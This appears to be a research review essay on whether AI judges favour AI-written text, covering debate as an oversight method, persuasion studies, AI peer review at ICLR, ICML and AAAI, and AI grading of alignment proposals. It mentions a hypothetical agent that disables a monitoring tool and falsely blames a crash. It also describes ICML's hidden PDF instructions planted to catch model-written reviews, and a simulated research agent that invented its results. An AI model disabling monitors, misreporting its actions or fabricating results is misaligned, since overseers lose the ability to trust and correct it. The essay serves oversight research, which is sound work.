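Now suppose that an honest human debates a dishonest AI. The table gives the human's chance of winning:

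| Human's argument advantage | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 82% | 73% | 62% |

An honest human debater becomes more likely to lose than to win once the judge's preference for AI-authored arguments, b, exceeds the advantage the human gets from having the better argument. That advantage is small on hard questions, so a preference that would do little harm on an easy question can reverse the usual result on a hard one.

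The experiment by Laurito and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large b could be. Models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and people chose them 61% of the time, a gap of 0.8 in log-odds. Choosing between abstracts is not the same as judging a debate, but a preference of that size would reduce the human's chance in the middle row from 73% to 55%.

When debaters come from different developers, a judge's preference for its own model family can help only one of them. The preference that Awuni and colleagues found in a Qwen evaluator for Qwen's answers is equivalent to about 0.3 in log-odds. If an honest AI with a log-odds advantage of 1.0 faced a debater from the judge's family, a preference of that size would lower the honest AI's chance of winning from 73% to 67%. The preference cancels out if both debaters are copies of the same model.

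Even when two copies of the same model debate each other, the judge's bias b cancels out only if both texts trigger it equally. If the judge is actually responding to predictable wording, the copy that writes more predictably gains an advantage, although neither side benefits on average from being an AI.

A judge's general preference for AI-written arguments matters most when a human argues against an AI. For example, a developer might ask outside researchers to criticise an AI-written safety assessment and have an AI judge decide which objections stand. The researchers would start at a disadvantage equal to the judge's bias, b.

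An AI judge that favours AI-written text could also undervalue human testimony. Suppose an engineer reports that an AI agent switched off a monitoring tool, while the agent's own polished account blames a crash. Even if both debaters are AIs, the one supporting the engineer could be at a disadvantage because it has to rely on a person's words while its opponent relies on the agent's.

The preference can also apply to the texts being debated. If two AIs argue over whether a human-written research proposal is better than an AI-written one, the effect of the debaters' authorship cancels out, but the judge may still favour the AI-written proposal. This adds a term to the model, c × (T_A − T_B), where T is 1 if the text a side defends is machine-written and 0 if it is human-written. The effect c could be smaller than b if the judge sees only short extracts, or if the debaters paraphrase the human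 proposal.

### Debates between AI systems

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The judge could not read the story, although a tool showed whether the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Without help, AI judges picked the right answer 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, these figures rose to 76% and 88%. With consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, they were 54% and 78%.

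Because copies of one model argued both sides, judge accuracy also measures the honest side's advantage. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to log-odds of 1.1, and 88% to 2.0, so the lower two rows of the table are realistic for such questions. These accuracies are averages, and the advantage must have been much smaller on some questions.

The experimenters also made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model judged most convincing. This helped the honest side more than the dishonest side, as the theory of debate requires. However, AI judges had given two of the weaker debaters very different ratings, while human judges were about equally accurate with both. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models differ in what persuades them.

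Much of the benefit in this experiment may come from the hidden story, because the debaters could supply evidence that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks, which also covered mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Debate clearly improved on letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it gave little or no advantage on the other tasks. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant so often has to defend a wrong answer.

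In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. A proposer model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy baseline had a proposer but no critic.

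Debate improved the verdicts in three of five debater-judge pairings, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no measurable difference in the other two. The successful pairings had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic wrote. Without a critic, the judge in one unsuccessful pairing did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that reviewers examined. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working out who was right.

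Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The conditions still suggest that a pro-AI preference would have the most influence when a judge merely weighs two accounts, since the judge is then more exposed to how each is written. A judge that runs a human critic's counterexample has evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote the criticism. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. If this holds for human critics, they may need to write only one good objection, provided that the judge checks it.

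*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 can correct a judge's existing beliefs. Its 507 human participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of them, by design, began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

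AI judges had mixed results. With no belief planted in the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not statistically significant), and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The contrast in the paper's title refers to the change in accuracy, not its final level. The five proprietary models ended between 79% and 96%, far above the human judges. These models already answered most questions correctly at the start, so they had less room to improve and were poor stand-ins for a supervisor who knows less than the debaters.

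To make the comparison fairer, the experimenters told some AI judges to hold a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are only suggestive, because an instructed belief may not work like one a person actually holds, but they indicate that some AI judges are hard to correct even when one debater is right. Errors shared by debater and judge would make this problem worse.

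*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that AI judges given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew those personas, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Neither kind of judge is reliably better across these experiments, and because all the debaters were AIs, the experiments cannot measure the size of b.

### Persuasive debaters and biased judges

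An AI may beat a human before an AI judge simply because it argues more persuasively. This counts as part of the argument advantage, *a*, because a judge unaffected by authorship would also respond to it.

AI systems persuade people better than experts do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with a persuader. AI moved their views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

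Speed and length seem to explain most of the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

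AI also outperformed human persuaders in an experiment where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months after the conversations about policy. By then, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

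A persuasive AI could therefore win a debate for the wrong answer even if b were zero. A word limit could help considerably, but replacing the judge might not help at all. Many debate protocols already have a limit, which should remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. But their conversations had no opponent to answer the AI's claims, so the result may not apply directly to debate. An AI's persuasiveness may also depend on which side it is assigned, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue better for positions they already hold.

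To separate the judge's preference from the debater's skill, experimenters can give the same debates to human judges:

**b ≈ log-odds that the AI wins before AI judges − log-odds that it wins before human judges**

This difference excludes persuasion that works equally well on AI and human judges, whether or not the arguments deserved to win. Like excess preference, it includes any human dislike of AI-written prose.

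Human judges can be biased too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on early information. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). It helped that side whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

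Their statistical model has the same form as the one above, with rhetorical tricks in place of AI authorship. A shift of 8.6 points corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.35, which would be enough to cancel the honest side's advantage in the top row of the table. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

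Liu and colleagues used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so their experiment can't establish whether models are more or less susceptible than people. Their results still show that experimenters need to balance speaking order and style before using human verdicts as the reference judgement.

### Human and AI debaters before an AI judge

No experiment appears to have tested the central case, in which an honest human debates an AI before an AI judge on a question with a known answer, so the claim that a pro-AI preference would make the human lose is untested. A few similar experiments suggest how large the effect might be.

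The most closely related study is *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Ten experienced debaters argued in Chinese against a team of AI agents on motions from major competitions. An automated judge built on GPT-4o-mini assessed each debate three times, and three experienced human judges also voted on it. Each verdict gave one point to the winner, or half a point to each side for a tie.

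Across 30 debates, the AI judge gave the AI team an average of 2.58 points out of 3 and the human debaters 0.42. The human judges also preferred the AI team, but only by 1.78 to 1.22. The AI team therefore received 86% of the points from the AI judge and 59% from the human judges. On the 200-point scale used earlier, the AI judge's excess preference was 53 points, which falls between the results of Laurito and colleagues for GPT-4's abstracts and its product descriptions.

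The two results are 1.8 and 0.4 in log-odds, which implies a b of about 1.4. For comparison, Khan and colleagues' best GPT-4-Turbo debater was 201 points above a GPT-3.5 debater on the Elo scale used in chess, which is equivalent to 1.2 in log-odds. If the estimate of 1.4 were right, being human would put a debater at a greater disadvantage before this AI judge than being GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4-Turbo did in that experiment.

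There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. The human debaters spoke aloud and software transcribed their speeches, while the AI team produced finished prose. Zhang and colleagues think that verbal tics and transcription errors lowered the human scores, and that the AI judge penalised the speakers for not citing sources as fully as a written text can. The AI judge's marks partly fit this explanation. The human side scored lowest on language, with 0.30 points out of 3, but its highest score, for argument, was only 0.60.

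A larger set of speeches suggests that transcription need not have this effect. In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), models rated 631 debate speeches that people had already rated from 1 to 5. Of these, 152 were transcripts of speeches by expert human debaters. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human speeches an average rating of about 4, close to the human raters' average. This result weakens the transcription explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the transcripts may have been cleaner than Zhang and colleagues' and the judge was a different model.

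The same ratings also suggest that AI judges don't prefer all machine-written text. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. When Sternlicht and colleagues added speeches by GPT-4.1, all five AI judges scored them above the human experts' speeches. Two of the judges, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, aren't GPT models, so same-family preference can't fully explain the result. But nobody collected human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, which may have been better.

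Expert opinion gives some support to that possibility. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) set an AI system against human-written opening cases in 20 simulated rounds. The system won 85% of rounds when judged by Gemini, 80% by Claude and 83% by GPT-4.1, although 83% is not a possible share of 20 rounds unless some counted as fractions. In a separate blind test, five experienced debate coaches rated the quality of the system's arguments at 4.32 out of 5 and human-written arguments at 3.65. The coaches judged only six arguments and no complete rounds, so their margin can't be compared with the AI judges'. Both groups favoured the AI system, and the experiment provides no evidence that the AI judges' preference was excessive.

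AI judges can also favour one side of a motion regardless of who argues for it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models awarded 71.7% of debates to the opposition, although the experimenters tried to choose balanced topics. This bias of 0.9 in log-odds is large enough to distort the results of a 30-debate sample if human debaters happened to argue one side more often.

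A better experiment would keep the case fixed and change only the advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, did this with 15 appeal cases on which the original judges had disagreed. They gave AI judges the facts and competing arguments by different models, then measured how much the verdict depended on which model argued each side. Adding human lawyers, and a human panel to judge the same arguments, would let researchers estimate how much more AI judges favour AI-written arguments than human judges do. Repeating the experiment on questions with known answers would then show how often this preference makes the honest side lose.

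Such an experiment would also have to allow for judges that are more decisive than people. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong AI judges may exaggerate real differences between good and bad speeches. If the AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment agreed with the human judges about which side was better but was far more consistent, it would have awarded the AI team much more than 59% of the points even without a pro-AI preference. The debates that human judges awarded to the human side would help separate the two explanations. A more decisive judge should agree with those verdicts even more firmly, while a judge with a pro-AI preference should overturn many of them. The averages over 30 debates can't show which of these happened.

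## AI reviewers of safety papers

Debates between a human and an AI are rare, but human-written and AI-written papers regularly compete for places at the same conferences. Some conferences publish their reviews, so researchers can check for a preference for AI-written papers in real decisions as well as in experiments.

### How AI enters peer review

Much AI reviewing is informal, with human reviewers using a language model to write part or all of a review. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used word frequencies to estimate how much of a text came from a model. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, 26.7% of reviews passed their threshold of 15% machine-written text, up from 15.5% of reviews a year earlier. Roughly half of the metareviews, in which a senior researcher weighs the reviews and recommends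 a decision, also passed the threshold, but only about 3% of papers did.

The share of AI-written reviews was probably higher in 2026. Pangram, which makes detection software, classified 21% of ICLR's reviews that year (15,899) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The software made very few mistakes on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, but that test can't show whether it distinguishes a fully generated review from a human one polished by a model. Detectors can confuse the two, so 21% may be too high.

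In 2026, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for the result. For 2027, ICLR wants reviewers to write a first draft of each review without AI, which the organisers can compare with the final version. Reviewers who break this rule may have all their own papers rejected. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI.

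ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models in 2026. One banned it, and the other let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers enforced the ban. Each PDF contained hidden instructions telling any model that read it to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. This caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. The number of violations was probably higher, because the method works mainly on reviewers who paste in a model's output unchanged.

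The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence has commissioned AI reviews of its submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review stage in less than a day, for under $1 each. The system checked each paper in stages, using tools to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its draft review. Each paper also had at least two human reviews.

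In a survey about AAAI's AI review pilot with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. The system gave no scores or recommendations, and only 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said it had changed their view of a paper. Any preference for AI-authored arguments would therefore have had limited influence on decisions. AAAI is continuing the pilot in revised form for 2027, but tells human reviewers that they may use tools to improve a review's wording, not to generate its content.

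Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used AI reviewers to decide which papers human experts would review. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, each with an AI as its main author. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who could not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48 of them.

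Scores varied widely between AI reviewers. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23, although all three had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on human reviews from ICLR. On the 79 papers that human experts also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini's review called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results.

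Agents4Science had no human-authored papers, so it can't show whether AI reviewers prefer AI-authored ones. Papers whose human co-authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. The overall selection process, which included human judgement, therefore didn't reward greater AI involvement.

### Where safety research is reviewed

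Safety papers submitted to these conferences face the same reviewing rules as other machine-learning research. Others appear as preprints, technical reports from AI companies or posts on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum, often without formal peer review. Colleagues may check this work before it appears, and readers can criticise it afterwards. An AI reviewer wouldn't decide whether such work is published, but could influence which findings a laboratory reads or acts on. Review can also take place entirely within an automated research project.

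The best evidence on how AI reviewers treat AI-written papers comes from conferences, so it may not apply to these other forms of review.

### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which AI wrote half the papers and did all the reviewing. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics, including reasoning, code generation and image generation. An AI research agent used each submission's keywords to write its own paper on the same subject. It searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote the paper in ICLR's format. The agent predicted the results instead of running the experiments, which would have taken too long.

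A second agent, based on DeepSeek-R1, reviewed all 200 papers. It played three reviewers, who scored each paper from 1 to 10, read a reply from simulated authors and scored it again. It then played an area chair, who gave a seventh score. Papers that averaged at least 6 counted as "accepted". In a preliminary test on human submissions to ICLR 2025, the same method predicted 73.7% of the real decisions.

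The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%, with ties in the rest. The review agent accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94, but both are near the acceptance threshold, so a small difference in score went with a large difference in acceptance.

DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the AI papers, so the reviews could have reflected self-preference. When Li and colleagues repeated the reviews on three topics with two models from other developers, those models also favoured the AI-written papers. GPT-4o scored them 0.18 points higher on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.35 points higher, compared with 0.26 for DeepSeek-R1.

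To find out whether the AI-written papers were actually better, Li and colleagues asked 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science to compare 15 of the pairs. Seven had reviewed papers before, and three had co-authored the study. Two people judged each pair without being told who had written the papers. Of the 30 judgements, 17 (56.7%) favoured the human-written paper, 10 (33.3%) favoured the AI-written paper, and three were ties.

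This is a rather weak check. The researchers chose the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, in which the AI-written papers led by an average of 0.8 points. The AI reviewer was also most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper in these pairs, so people might have agreed with it more often on the other 85. If the annotators had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would have occurred about a quarter of the time. People don't seem to have shared the AI reviewer's strong preference in these cases, but the comparison can't show how much of the overall gap was unwarranted.

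The research agent could predict results that supported its idea, while the human authors had to report what they found. A reviewer who took the numbers at face value might reasonably find the AI-written paper more convincing. This would not be a preference for AI-written work, because a human author who invented results could gain the same advantage. It would still be a serious failure of review, since none of the AI-written papers had any real experimental evidence.

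A separate experiment provides better evidence that AI reviewers reward machine-written prose. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. After the model had rewritten 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase is almost as large as the original gap between AI-written and human-written papers. Some of it may be deserved if the rewritten papers were easier to read, but the research had not changed.

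### Papers about risks and limitations

Li and colleagues also had a model revise the rejected papers in response to the AI reviews, for up to five rounds. All the AI-written papers passed within two rounds, but 5% of the human-written papers were still rejected after five. The lower-scoring human papers disproportionately concerned biases, risks, attacks and limitations, so the researchers looked more closely at what they call critical statements.

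Li and colleagues counted negative words in each abstract, using a list that includes "risk", "threat", "harmful", "attacks" and "misalignment". Human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts contained more of these words, while AI-written papers tended to score higher. They suggest that framing explains the difference, because the AI-written abstracts kept a positive tone however many negative words they contained.

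Safety researchers can hardly avoid these words. If the pattern holds for their papers, AI reviewers could mark down a human-written paper for describing a danger bleakly and mark up an AI-written paper for presenting the same danger more positively. They would then favour AI-written work more strongly in safety research than elsewhere, and would encourage human authors to make their findings sound more reassuring.

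The evidence for this is thin. It is a correlation among 100 papers of each kind, and papers that criticise existing methods may have other weaknesses that human reviewers would also mark down. Li and colleagues argue that human experts valued the papers the AI kept rejecting, but ICLR's reviewers had given those papers only about 5 out of 10, and just one was accepted.

One of the study's sample reviews shows how a critical paper might lose marks for reasons other than its tone. The simulated area chair gave a score of 5 to a paper on whether language models make fair predictions from tables of data, mainly because it confirmed known biases without offering new methods. A safety paper that documents a danger before anyone has found a remedy could face the same objection, whatever its tone. Rewriting the same abstract in a bleaker or more hopeful tone would help show whether reviewers are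 responding to the tone or to the lack of new methods.

### Real conference reviews

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 125,000 pairings of a paper with one of its reviews, from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. They called a paper or review AI-assisted if they estimated that more than 15% of its text came from a model. ICLR is the most useful of the three because it also publishes the papers it rejects. Its average ratings for 2024 and 2025, on a ten-point scale, were:

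| | Human-written review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but especially to AI-assisted ones. Some research areas might have both higher ratings and more AI use, so Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression that controls for subject area:

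**rating = β₀ + β₁ × P + β₂ × R + β₃ × P × R + subject-area effect**

P is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 for an AI-assisted review and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the difference in rating between AI-assisted and human-written papers when the review is human-written. β₂ is how much higher AI-assisted reviews rate human-written papers than human-written reviews do. The coefficient of interest, β₃, is how much larger that gap is for AI-assisted papers. It was 0.376 points, with a 95% interval from 0.221 to 0.532.

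AI-assisted papers scored lower on average than human-written papers, by 0.97 points in human-written reviews and 0.59 points in AI-assisted reviews. The smaller gap in AI-assisted reviews is an excess preference for AI-assisted papers, measured against the human-written reviews.

The regression compares reviews of different papers, so it would overstate the reviewers' leniency if AI-assisted reviews happened to go to the better AI-assisted papers. To address this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review and subtracted each paper's average rating in human-written reviews from its average in AI-assisted reviews. Ratings in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for human-written ones. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.096 points, down from 0.376 in the regression, with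 a one-sided p-value of 0.058.

Leniency towards weak papers could account for what remains. Sharma and colleagues sorted papers by the rating in one randomly chosen human review, which they left out of the comparison. Among papers rated 3 or below, AI-assisted reviews gave ratings about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human-written reviews did, but the ratings were about the same for better papers. Of the papers they sorted, 52% of the AI-assisted ones were rated 3 or below, compared with 27.5% of the human-written ones.

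As a rough calculation, suppose that AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in the lowest group and nothing to the others. AI-assisted papers then gain an average of 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points, and human-written papers gain 0.275 × 0.45 = 0.12. The difference is 0.11 points, slightly more than the 0.096 observed, even though reviewers in this example treat equally good papers the same way.

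Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent favouritism is spurious. This is the most likely explanation, but their data don't rule out a small preference. When they repeated the same-paper comparison within four quality groups, the differences were 0.038, 0.082, −0.090 and 0.369 points, from the weakest papers to the strongest. None was statistically significant, but the strongest group contained only 29 AI-assisted papers. The regression still showed extra leniency of around 0.5 points for papers of middling quality, and of 0.183 points at NeurIPS 2025, which used a six-point scale.

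Among papers that ICLR accepted, the estimate was 0.134 points and no longer significant. But its interval ran from −0.120 to 0.387, so the result is compatible with both no preference and the original estimate of 0.376.

### Leniency without preference

If an AI reviewer is equally lenient towards every paper, its leniency doesn't affect the excess preference for AI-written papers. But if it is lenient only towards weak papers, and AI-written papers are more often weak, the excess preference rises.

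An extreme example is a reviewer that gives every paper 6.5, and so has no preference for AI-written ones. If human reviewers score AI-assisted papers 0.97 points below human-written ones, as they did at ICLR, this reviewer's excess preference is 0 − (−0.97) = 0.97 points, more than twice what the regression found. An evaluator can therefore have a positive excess preference only because it is poor at recognising weak work.

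Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 60 AI-assisted and 480 human-written papers from ICLR 2025, with no person adjusting the ratings. Almost all of its ratings were between 6 and 7, regardless of how good human reviewers thought the paper was. It rated AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did and human-written papers 1.62 points higher, a difference of about 0.63.

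This difference was only −0.04 points in a sample of accepted ICLR papers. It was also close to zero at NeurIPS and ICML, whose public records consist mostly of accepted papers. This fits the leniency explanation, because leniency towards weak papers does little to raise the ratings of good ones. But when a reviewer gives nearly every paper a 6 or 7, any preference it has can barely affect the ratings, so these results are only modest evidence that GPT-4o had no preference.

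Other models show the same leniency. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, gave nine open-weight models the full text of papers that people had already reviewed. The models' average ratings ranged from about 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. Their typical error was 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or below, and about 1 point or less on papers rated 7 or above.

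Careful instructions may not solve the problem. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), Zhu, Xiong and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to look hard for weaknesses and gave it a reference paper for each possible rating. The model still overrated papers that human reviewers had rated poorly.

Some newer models are stricter. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median rating of 4, the same as human reviewers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 6. Weak AI-written papers may therefore benefit little from leniency when GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 reviews them.

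At the top of the scale, none of the three models rated the papers that ICLR selected for talks differently from those it selected for posters, whereas human reviewers gave the two groups medians of 6.5 and 5.33. GPT-5.4 and Claude also rated the papers selected for talks lower than people did. If the best papers are mostly human-written, underrating them would also favour AI-written work by narrowing the gap between the two.

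A model's leniency can also depend on the task. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the existing reviews of 230 papers and asked it to make the final decisions, it accepted 19.1% of the papers, whereas ICLR had accepted 46.5%. A developer who measures a model's strictness as a reviewer can't assume it will be equally strict when making final decisions.

Leniency can have the same effect as a preference for AI-written papers if it lets through weak ones that a human reviewer would have rejected. Sharma and colleagues worry that this could happen under ICML's 2026 rules, which matched reviewers allowed to use language models with authors who had agreed to it. But leniency also helps weak human-written papers.

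### AI-authored and AI-assisted papers

The findings of *LLM-REVal* and Sharma and colleagues appear to conflict, possibly because they studied very different papers. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, AI wrote every part of the papers, including the ideas and the invented results. In Sharma and colleagues' conference data, a paper could count as AI-assisted even if people had done all the research and a model had only polished a fraction of the text. A reviewer that prefers AI-made ideas or arguments might therefore favour the simulated papers but not the AI-assisted conference papers.

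The reviewers also differed, because the model's scores decided the outcome in the simulation, while a person could ignore or correct the model's suggestions in the conference data. The extra leniency was 0.63 points when GPT-4o reviewed papers alone and 0.096 points in AI-assisted reviews of the same paper. People may have corrected some of the model's leniency, or used the model only to expand on judgements they had already made.

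Leniency toward weak papers can't fully explain the simulation's result, because it can raise them to the level of better papers but not above them. The AI-written papers in *LLM-REVal* came out ahead in 66% of pairs, so either they were better or something like their prose or invented results made them seem better. The polishing experiment suggests that prose was at least part of the reason.

In a simulation, researchers can match topics and change a paper's wording while keeping its content, which they can't do with real submissions. But the result depends on how they build the AI author and reviewer. Conference data come from real papers and decisions, but reviewers choose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who do may be more lenient anyway. ICML's *LLM Policy* could help with this problem, because the conference used randomisation to compare outcomes under its two reviewing policies.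 The detector that Sharma and colleagues used is based on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may miss text by other models.

For papers that people write with some help from AI, the evidence suggests that AI reviewers are lenient and have at most a small preference for AI-written text. A larger preference is plausible when an AI alone reviews papers written entirely by AI, but the human check in *LLM-REVal* is too small to estimate its size.

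No one has tested whether AI reviewers favour AI-written safety papers. Neither study sampled safety papers specifically. *LLM-REVal* covered general machine-learning topics, although some of the papers discussed risks and biases. Sharma and colleagues' data included safety papers, but ICLR's 2025 categories grouped them with work on fairness, privacy and societal considerations, and the researchers did not estimate the effect for that group separately.

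## AI graders of alignment research proposals

Unlike a finished paper, a research proposal has no results to check its claims against, so a grader has to predict what the project will find and how much the findings will matter. People are often poor at this too, so it is hard to tell how much of an AI grader's preference for machine-written proposals is unwarranted.

Public funders have restricted AI grading. As Liu and colleagues note in their study of physics proposals, the US National Institutes of Health forbid reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The National Science Foundation bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it hasn't approved, and the European Research Council requires them to make evaluative judgements themselves. These rules cover only the funders' own reviewers, so an AI company can still let a model rank its internal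 safety projects. In the automated programmes Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents would also propose the research directions.

### Why experts disagree

While building TASTE, Baig and colleagues collected scores for 135 proposals from ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

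The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 of these disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
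| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear whether the proposal answered the question behind it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Closer reading, clearer writing or a better literature search could settle about a third of these disagreements. The largest group concerns facts that nobody knows yet, and often the only way to learn them is to do the research. Researchers who weigh importance and tractability differently may still disagree afterwards.

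Discussion seems to improve agreement. Among judgements researchers made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the improvement probably came from the conversation and not just from pooling two opinions. Each of these figures is based on 70 comparisons or fewer.

Random disagreement among experts makes the estimate of excess preference less precise, but it doesn't create a false excess preference, because it affects human-written and machine-written proposals alike. A small panel can easily miss a real difference in quality.

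### Physics proposals by people and models

The best evidence that AI graders prefer AI-written proposals comes from physics. Liu and colleagues started with eight research projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology, each with a title, background and goal written by an expert. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan. Mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same material, giving 8 human-written and 24 AI-written proposals.

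The experimenters tried to keep the format from revealing the author. Every proposal had the same four headings and described its methods in at most five steps. ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human-written plans, with instructions to change the content as little as possible. All the writers knew the marking criteria in advance.

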